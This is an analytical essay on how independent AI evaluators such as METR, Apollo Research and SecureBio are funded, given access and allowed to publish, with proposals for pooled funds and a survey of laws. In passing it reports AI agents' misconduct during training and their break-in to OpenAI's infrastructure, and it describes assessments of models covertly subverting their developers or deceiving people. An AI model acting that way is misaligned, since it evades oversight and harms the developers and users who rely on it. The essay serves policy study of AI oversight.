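METR writes that it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on strong relationships with companies. For the same reason, it objected to relatively few redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant to the main assessment.

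A careful author would leave out weak claims anyway, but METR may have applied a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones. If it dropped half of the doubtful criticisms but kept all of the doubtful praise, the report would be too favorable overall, even if every sentence in it were fair. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot see what it left out.

The same pressure arose in the Hugging Face investigation, which was more urgent. The researchers found gaps in the data and received more complete records only on the last of their three visits to OpenAI. They could not access the model most responsible for the attack because OpenAI had shut it down.

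Wijk and colleagues mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the agents' earlier misconduct during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. An investigator who can't examine the company's response can explain what the agents did but can't judge whether the company handled it well.

METR and Redwood Research changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, according to Reuters. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about what to write, edit and redact.

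An evaluator might also soften a report for the public's benefit, because it thinks a harsh one would lead developers to shut out all evaluators. It might be right, but a developer can then get gentler treatment without threatening anyone, just by being likely to withdraw access when criticized.

### Three days in October

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators much more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said evaluators should have editorial independence.

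In private, the companies were more cautious. As late as 5 October, they were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. The negotiators had also discussed having a developer's employees watch the embedded teams at work.

Anthropic told Reuters that this wasn't an accurate description of all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators reveal whether it had made major redactions.

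In September, evaluators asked in a public letter for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers should also allow prompt publication and private interviews with staff. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### Anthropic's three levels

CNA describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second level, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact parts of the report, but evaluators can challenge those redactions in public. The third level adds access close to an employee's.

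METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Six of its researchers can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the basic design of the neural network).

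SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

A trial period makes sense for Anthropic, which has to find out whether it can trust a new evaluator with secrets. But it also gives the evaluator the most to gain from being agreeable in its first review. SecureBio has to ask Anthropic for permission to publish while Anthropic is deciding whether to promote it. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by stating in advance what an evaluator must do to be promoted, such as protect confidential information and meet deadlines, so that a harsh conclusion couldn't count against it.

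### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI says that before it signed its agreements on 16 November, outside teams usually tested an early version of a model with their own methods. ITPro reports that under the new agreements, they can also use some of the source code, training data, monitoring systems and documents that OpenAI's own researchers use.

Each evaluator has a defined task. Apollo Research will assess four claims about "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developer. The claims are that training hasn't encouraged subversion, that tough tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

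METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. It can choose what to examine within that run, including versions of the model saved at different stages of training. OpenAI admits that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

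The other two pilots are Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests and Goodfire's work on models in training. The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR to the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion | Quality and coverage of alignment tests |
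| Duration | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
| Resources | METR's own funds; Anthropic's laptops and offices | Tools and computing from OpenAI | Tools and computing from OpenAI |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
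| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information |
| Describing limits | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI's general practice lets evaluators disclose major redactions |

METR takes no cash under either company's agreement, but OpenAI may be paying its other evaluators.

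Both companies chose their evaluators, which the factories in Gujarat were no longer allowed to do. Nobody has arranged for a second team to repeat any of the work. Apart from METR's independent funding, the agreements therefore include little of what may have made the Indian auditors more honest.

### Talking to employees

The rules on interviews are probably the biggest difference between the two companies. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If OpenAI hasn't approved her as a contact, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. An employee therefore can't use this route to report a problem without her managers knowing.

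Even if OpenAI has approved her, Apollo can't simply publish what she said. It must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from the system's logs, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI refuses, the terms Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to report the refusal and explain how it limits the assessment.

This rule has some merit. Employees can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a formal statement is more reliable than a remark over lunch. OpenAI would also look bad if it often refused. But readers learn from a refusal only that something is missing. The engineer may also worry about what will happen to her, since OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

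One of the three, Tomek Korbak, wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had access like an employee's and weren't "hired to do a specific job", according to Boise State Public Radio. He thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's September promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment.

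Both have a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point. An employee can usually talk to any colleague and read the company's internal messages. OpenAI's evaluators can't, though OpenAI says they can ask to speak to more people.

Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He and Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, still regard the pilots as reasonable first steps. Mother Jones is more critical, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI have the final say on much of what evaluators examine or set different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.

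By Mother Jones's standard, no voluntary evaluation would be truly independent, including those under Anthropic's agreement with METR, because a company can always refuse to let evaluators in. A more useful measure is how much an evaluator can find out and reveal once the company has agreed. By that measure, METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI.

### Secrets that are also evidence

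Developers have good reasons to limit publication. A rival could save months of work by learning how Anthropic trains its models, and an attacker could use a detailed account of a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. Evaluators also move between companies and may take what they learn with them. Customers' data and legal advice deserve protection in any industry.

An evaluator's evidence can include facts the developer wants to keep secret. Suppose METR concludes that a new training method makes models more likely to deceive people. To convince readers, it would have to describe the method, which is what the developer most wants to hide. If the developer redacts the description, readers see the conclusion without the main evidence for it.

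According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, but it can withhold data because of security risks, intellectual property or technical problems. Most unfavourable data about a frontier model could plausibly fall under one of these exceptions. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI withheld data for the reason it gives or because the data is embarrassing.

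An evaluator's right to describe redactions is valuable. METR can tell readers that Anthropic removed the main evidence for a claim and that METR disagrees with the decision. Reuters reports that METR also intends to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. Such disclosures make unnecessary secrecy harmful to a developer, because readers may assume the worst.

It is only a partial answer. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. METR began that work before the October agreement, so later redactions may be narrower, but Anthropic still has reason to keep the evidence from competitors.

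The developer could show the full report to a few trusted people who don't work for it or a rival, such as security-cleared government staff, and they could say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. This would protect the developer's secrets better than publishing the full report. It would also give the evaluator a way to challenge excessive redactions, provided that the developer didn't choose the readers.

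### Can six people inspect a frontier developer?

Even with generous terms, a small team can examine only part of a large company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside big banks, but Krell replied that a large bank has whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

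Anthropic has almost 900 employees for each METR researcher. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, was much more positive in the same article and called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both men sell security services, and neither appears to have worked with METR at Anthropic.

Krell is right that a small team will miss things, but how much it misses depends on who chooses what it reads. Suppose the six researchers read 200 internal incident reports picked at random. If a serious problem is common enough to appear in one report in a hundred, they have about an 87% chance of reading at least one such report, whether the company has 2,000 reports or 200,000.

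The researchers are much worse at finding rare problems. If only one report in 10,000 reveals a serious problem, their chance of seeing it falls to about 2%. A rare event could be the most important thing that happened at the company all year, and in that case the researchers need an employee to tell them where to look.

The 87% also depends on METR choosing the reports. If the developer picked the 200, it could leave out every serious one, and doubling the team wouldn't help. Six people with unrestricted access to the records and staff could therefore learn more than 60 people who see only what the company has selected. Apollo also has six people at OpenAI, but they can examine only agreed claims, models and periods.

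## Which rules protect independence, and what do they do to pay and hiring?

A compulsory fund that chooses and pays evaluators would do the most to end their dependence on developers' money, and it could also raise their pay. The fund wouldn't give them access to developers' systems, so they would also need a legal right to it. Several other rules make evaluators more independent but make hiring harder, because they reduce evaluators' income or make their jobs less attractive. Existing law provides few of these protections. Illinois is the only US state to require outside audits, but its law doesn't apply until 2028 and has developers commission the audits themselves.

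The table gives the likely effect of each rule on the pay gap and on how much evaluators depend on developers for money, access, methods and data, and future jobs.

| Rule | Dependence it reduces | Effect on the pay gap |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators refuse developers' fees | Money | Widens it |
| Staff can't assess companies whose shares they own | Money | Little, but hiring from developers gets harder |
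| Evaluators can't sell developers other services | Money | Widens it |
| Staff must wait before joining a developer | Future jobs | Makes the gap matter more |
| Evaluators keep their test questions secret | Methods and data | None |
| Developers pay into a compulsory fund | Money | Narrows it |
| Evaluators have a legal right of access | Access and data | None directly |
| Developers must have audits but choose the auditor | Access, in part | Narrows it only if audits need scarce experts |
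| Governments do the evaluating | Money, and access if they have legal powers | Widens it |

### The rules evaluators set themselves

METR says its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in the reports they affect. Disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict. METR removes one conflict by taking no payment for evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats donors' grants as resources an evaluator controls, but free credits from a developer as only partly under its control, because the developer can withdraw them. By that standard, METR controls the money it spends on salaries but only partly controls the computing it gets through free tokens.

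METR also needs developers' cooperation for most of its evaluations. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, that anyone can download, so METR could test them without asking the developers.

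Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks developers to pay a fair market price, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The ban on investments matters more now that Apollo is a company with shares to sell, because it rules out a stake like the one Anthropic took in Goodfire. Fees can pay for higher salaries without donors, but Apollo could lose future income if a developer dislikes a report.

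Evaluators have also agreed on some common rules in AEF-1, a voluntary standard that METR staff helped write. It comes from a network that Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a group of leading independent evaluators working in the public interest. Under AEF-1, an evaluator should at least be able to ask the model anything, and ideally see the model's internal workings. It should have enough time and computing power to follow up unexpected results, and it should control the scope, the methods and how it presents the findings. AEF-1 also covers the recusal of people with conflicts of interest and pay that depends on results.

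The recusal rule could make hiring harder. Under AEF-1, nobody should evaluate a company if they or an immediate relative directly own its shares. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) endorses this rule. Suppose METR hires a researcher who left Anthropic in December 2026. Under Anthropic's rules for its stock market listing, she would probably have been able to sell only 10% of her shares so far. Until she could sell the rest, she could work on OpenAI's models but not on Anthropic's, which she knows best. Selling would also mean giving up any later rise in the share price. The rule therefore makes moving to an evaluator more expensive for the people evaluators find hardest to recruit.

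AEF-1 doesn't bind developers, so OpenAI could give SecureBio far less time with Astra than the standard says evaluators often need. SecureBio promises to state in its public reports when it had too little access, which warns readers but doesn't give it more time. SecureBio also says developers have no authority to redact unfavourable findings from its model assessments. However, it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current work for the company. That rule may not cover this work, which reviews a risk report rather than testing a model, but the case still shows that an evaluator's own rules can do little when the developer sets the terms.

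Evaluators have more control over their methods. SecureBio keeps a private holdout set and checks whether models do unusually well on its other questions. It reports only summary scores to developers, so they can't tell which questions a model got wrong and train it on them. A pilot described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) went further by hiding the evaluator's test prompts from Google. These measures reduce the risk that developers train models to pass a known test. They cost little and have no obvious effect on pay, but they don't help when the evidence is the developer's own records.

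### Turning evaluation into a profession

Brundage and colleagues want AI evaluation to become a profession like financial auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would face a waiting period. A non-profit overseer would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

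Developers and auditors would also use standard contract terms, so that developers couldn't shop for a favourable auditor. Today, if one evaluator insists on the right to tell readers about every redaction and a rival doesn't, a developer can hire the rival. With standard terms, both evaluators would have that right, and neither would lose work over it. The developer could still prefer the one with a reputation for gentle conclusions. Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

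The proposal by Brundage and colleagues would also reduce auditors' dependence on developers' methods. Auditors would define their own measures instead of only checking the tests a developer had selected, and their conclusions would lapse when important assumptions no longer held. At the highest of the four levels of assurance, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so for now even a very good auditor has to trust some things without verifying them.

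Limits on selling other services would protect evaluators' judgement but reduce their income. Kalkar and colleagues argue, by analogy with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that evaluators shouldn't sell advice or help with fixing problems to companies they evaluate. Suppose an evaluator has 30 staff who cost $500,000 each, and earns $10 million from evaluations and $5 million from advising the same developers. If it had to stop advising them, it would have to dismiss ten people, cut spending per person by a third, or raise its evaluation fees by half. A large company such as Accenture could more easily do without the income, but it has far more business with Anthropic to give up.

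Kalkar and colleagues also propose professional certificates that evaluators would have to renew. Evaluators would take practical tests, some disguised as ordinary work so that people couldn't make a special effort. Neither the criteria nor the institutions for such certificates exist yet. Strict certification would at first shrink an already small pool of evaluators. That would probably raise pay for those who passed, but it would also leave more evaluations undone.

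In the longer run, a recognised qualification could bring in people who have never worked for a developer and don't plan to. This would help because evaluators and developers' staff often know each other socially and think alike about the risks of AI, a problem that waiting periods don't address.

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to look beyond catastrophic risks to how people use AI in schools, offices and public services. An evaluation of an AI tutor would need someone who understands teaching as well as someone who understands AI models. Developers compete much less for teachers than for AI researchers, so an evaluator could hire for part of this work at ordinary salaries. But broadening evaluations in this way wouldn't help METR find people who can judge whether a model is likely to deceive its developer.

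### How a pooled fund would work

A pooled fund separates the companies that pay for evaluations from the people who choose the evaluators. In the version proposed by Kalkar and colleagues, it would work like this:

1. A law requires developers to pay a fee in advance, based on how much evaluation their models are likely to need.
2. An independent administrator collects the money. Developers and evaluators have no part in running it, and a public body approves its budget.
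3. An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify for which kinds of work.
4. Evaluators bid for each job with a plan that sets out the question, their methods and the evidence they need. A committee checks the quality of the plans before it compares their prices.
5. The developer can object if an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right qualifications, but it can't choose a replacement.
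6. The administrator pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work. A favourable result earns nothing extra, and neither does finding more faults.

Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations and retesting models, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could block this. The reserve would serve the same purpose as the back-checks in the Gujarat pollution experiment. But Kalkar and colleagues would assign evaluations by competition or rotation, not at random as in Gujarat, so experienced evaluators could still win most of the work.

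*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would help start the fund, but an independent non-profit would run it. Evaluators who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period.

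A voluntary fund could start much sooner because it doesn't require a law. But a developer that disliked the evaluations could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board's first six years, so it couldn't take that money back after an unwelcome decision. The board still depends on Meta to add more when the money runs low.

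Even a compulsory fund wouldn't make evaluators wholly independent of the industry. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US regulator's reviews of their products since 1992. No single company can withhold its fee over a decision it dislikes, but Congress has to renew the system every five years, after the regulator negotiates the terms with the industry. AI developers could likewise lobby together for a smaller fund or weaker evaluations, though this would be harder and more public than dropping one evaluator.

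The fund also wouldn't give evaluators access. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator who would make binding decisions on what a developer must show. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Developers would then have less reason to withhold records, because doing so wouldn't get them a pass.

Four members of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation wrote the paper, and the fund's money would go mainly to evaluators. That interest doesn't make the paper's proposal wrong, but the paper gives no estimate of what the proposal would cost developers.

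### What would it cost to pay 300 evaluators?

Suppose a compulsory fund pays 300 evaluators, more than six times METR's current staff, a salary of $500,000 each. That salary is the top of the range OpenAI advertised for its safety researchers in October 2026. The other figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| 300 salaries of $500,000 | $150m |
| Payroll taxes and benefits at 20% | $30m |
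| Support staff, computing, security and administration | $90m |
| **Total** | **$270m** |

A developer with revenue of $60 billion a year would spend 0.45% of it if it paid the whole $270 million itself. Anthropic spends about that much on its staff every two weeks. The $200 million a year that it expects to invest in its work with Accenture would cover almost three-quarters of the total.

How developers share the cost would matter more to the smaller ones. If six developers paid equal amounts, each would owe $45 million, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $60 billion but 9% for one with $500 million. If the fund instead charged in proportion to revenue, and the six had combined revenue of $150 billion, each would pay 0.18% of its revenue, or $108 million for the largest and $900,000 for the smallest. A charge based only on revenue would undercharge a small company with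 a dangerous model, which is one reason to base it on the expected evaluation work too.

Six contributions under Koivula and Tlaie's plan would total $60 million to $300 million. At $900,000 per evaluator, including support and computing, that would pay for 67 to 333 people. The top of the range is about right for this example, but the bottom would pay for a group only a little larger than METR.

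This levy would mainly allow many more people to earn METR's salaries. It would do little to raise them, because METR already promises base salaries that compete with the top developers'. It also wouldn't close the gap in equity. Using cash to match OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million would take another $450 million a year, raising the levy from 0.18% of revenue to 0.48%. Developers could afford that too, though voters and lawmakers might object to evaluators earning $2 million a year from a compulsory charge.

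A fund couldn't hire 300 good evaluators in its first year, however much money it had. If only 100 people had the necessary skills, trying to fill every post at once would either bid up their pay or lead the fund to hire 200 people who couldn't do the work. It would do better to start with perhaps 100 posts and spend some of the remaining money on training. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for training and new evaluators.

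### What the law requires now

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation of the models themselves. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, but not to use outside evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, does require independent assessments in some situations. Companies that sign the Code agree to use qualified outside evaluators unless the new model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

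Evaluators' pay can affect whether a developer qualifies for the second exception. If low pay leaves too few evaluators, a developer can truthfully report that no suitable one was available and continue without one, as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account. A fund that increased the supply of evaluators would make this exception harder to use.

The table compares the main laws, proposals and pledges as of late 2026.

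| Measure | Status | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Nothing; evaluators can apply for state recognition |
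| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in January 2028 | Have a yearly outside audit |
| Great American AI Act | Draft from June 2026 | Have an audit every six months |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Have an assessment every six months |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge from September 2026 | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. MINT Research reports that it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which will have to commission compliance audits and publish summaries. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the developers. If developers also pay for the audits they commission, that phrase must allow some payment. Depending on how the state interprets it, it might rule out an auditor that owns a developer's shares or gets most of its income from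 a single developer.

So far, California recognises evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them. Under SB 813, organisations can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut will approve up to five evaluators in a pilot programme. Companies that pass these evaluators' assessments can use the results as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, which gives them a reason to seek an evaluation, mainly when they expect to pass.

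Both federal proposals would have the government license evaluators. CAISI, the US government's evaluation institute, would do most of the licensing under the Great American AI Act, and its parent department, Commerce, would do it under the FRONTIER AI Act. The draft Great American AI Act would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws. Legal protection would help a small non-profit that one lawsuit could bankrupt. But the fear of lawsuits may help keep financial auditors honest, so complete protection for careless work could make evaluations worse. Neither proposal is law, and the FRONTIER AI Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

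The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that executives of six companies made in September 2026, doesn't change who chooses and pays evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues think a voluntary accord of this kind could make independent evaluation less meaningful. They point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. A developer can do much the same with evaluators under the accord. The accord does commit companies to more than the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommended, which was outside assessments only "where appropriate".

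Anthropic has also offered lawmakers a draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would then have real influence over the worst dangers, but a developer could ignore their findings about lesser ones.

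### Would compulsory audits attract researchers?

Compulsory audits could draw researchers from developers to evaluators by making evaluators' work more secure and more influential. If the law let an evaluator's report delay a release, some researchers who now think they can reduce the risks more from inside a developer might change their minds. An evaluator with guaranteed work could also offer permanent jobs without worrying about losing a donor. Researchers who have made a fortune from their shares may care less about taking a pay cut to move.

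The number of researchers a law would attract depends largely on how thorough the audits have to be. Suppose a law covers six developers. If each audit needed six people all year, like METR's team at Anthropic, evaluators would need 36 researchers, equivalent to most of METR's current staff. If two people could complete each audit in a month with a checklist, the same law would create one full-time job. Assessments every six months would double the work only if the second each year was as thorough as the first.

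Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both warn that evaluation could turn into box-ticking. The danger is greatest when a developer has to buy an audit but doesn't care what it finds. If a thorough audit costs $2 million, a checklist costs $300,000 and the law accepts either, the developer will buy the thorough one only if it expects at least $1.7 million of extra benefit. Otherwise the checklist firms will get the work. They will hire compliance staff rather than AI researchers, and evaluators that do thorough work will have no new money for salaries.

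A demanding standard would prevent this, but if the state accepted only evaluators that could do what METR does at Anthropic, few would qualify, and they could charge very high fees or leave developers waiting. Kalkar and colleagues propose raising the requirements gradually as methods improve. They would also license evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that a biology specialist wouldn't have to prove that it could test for deception. The overseer would check finished evaluations, some chosen at random, and stop giving work to evaluators with serious or repeated failures.

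Because METR doesn't accept payment for evaluations, more demand for audits under laws like the one in Illinois would bring it more work but no more money. It could use donations to fund some audits, start charging, or leave the work to organisations that charge. A compulsory fund might solve this, because an administrator that no developer controlled would pay METR. METR would have to decide whether this still counted as money from AI companies. There is a reasonable case that it wouldn't, since METR already accepts public money that comes partly from taxes on companies.

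Compulsory audits could also make it harder for evaluation organizations to hire, at least for a while. Developers would need staff to prepare for the audits and answer evaluators' questions, and former evaluators would be obvious candidates. The Illinois law leaves about 18 months between its signing and the first audit year, which is enough time to train some new evaluators but also gives developers time to recruit existing ones.

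### Government evaluators

Public evaluators don't need a developer's money, and some can evaluate a model without the developer's permission. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it. This includes access through the interface that outside programmers use and through "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. Draft rules from 2026 are more specific and list the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

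The institute argues that some serious risks can't be found through the ordinary interface and that clear rules would make long court battles over access less likely. No voluntary agreement gives this much access, since even METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have no such powers and test models by agreement with developers.

Governments have much more trouble offering competitive pay. The main US federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year, well below METR's minimum for general technical staff, though agencies can pay more in special cases. A researcher who could earn $500,000 in cash and far more in shares at OpenAI would have to give up most of her income to work for CAISI. As a result, a government with the authority to demand a developer's records might have no one who could interpret them.

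Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to exempt the body that licenses evaluators from government salary caps. The PCAOB is a precedent, because its staff aren't federal employees even though a government agency approves its budget. The same approach could work for an organisation that carries out evaluations, provided it was separate from the licensing body.

A government can also hire outside experts. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and METR already advises the European AI Office. If the Commission appointed a METR researcher, she could keep her METR salary and use the Commission's legal powers. The developer couldn't choose her, stop her pay or refuse her access to the model. It could still offer her a job afterwards, so she would also need a waiting period before working there.
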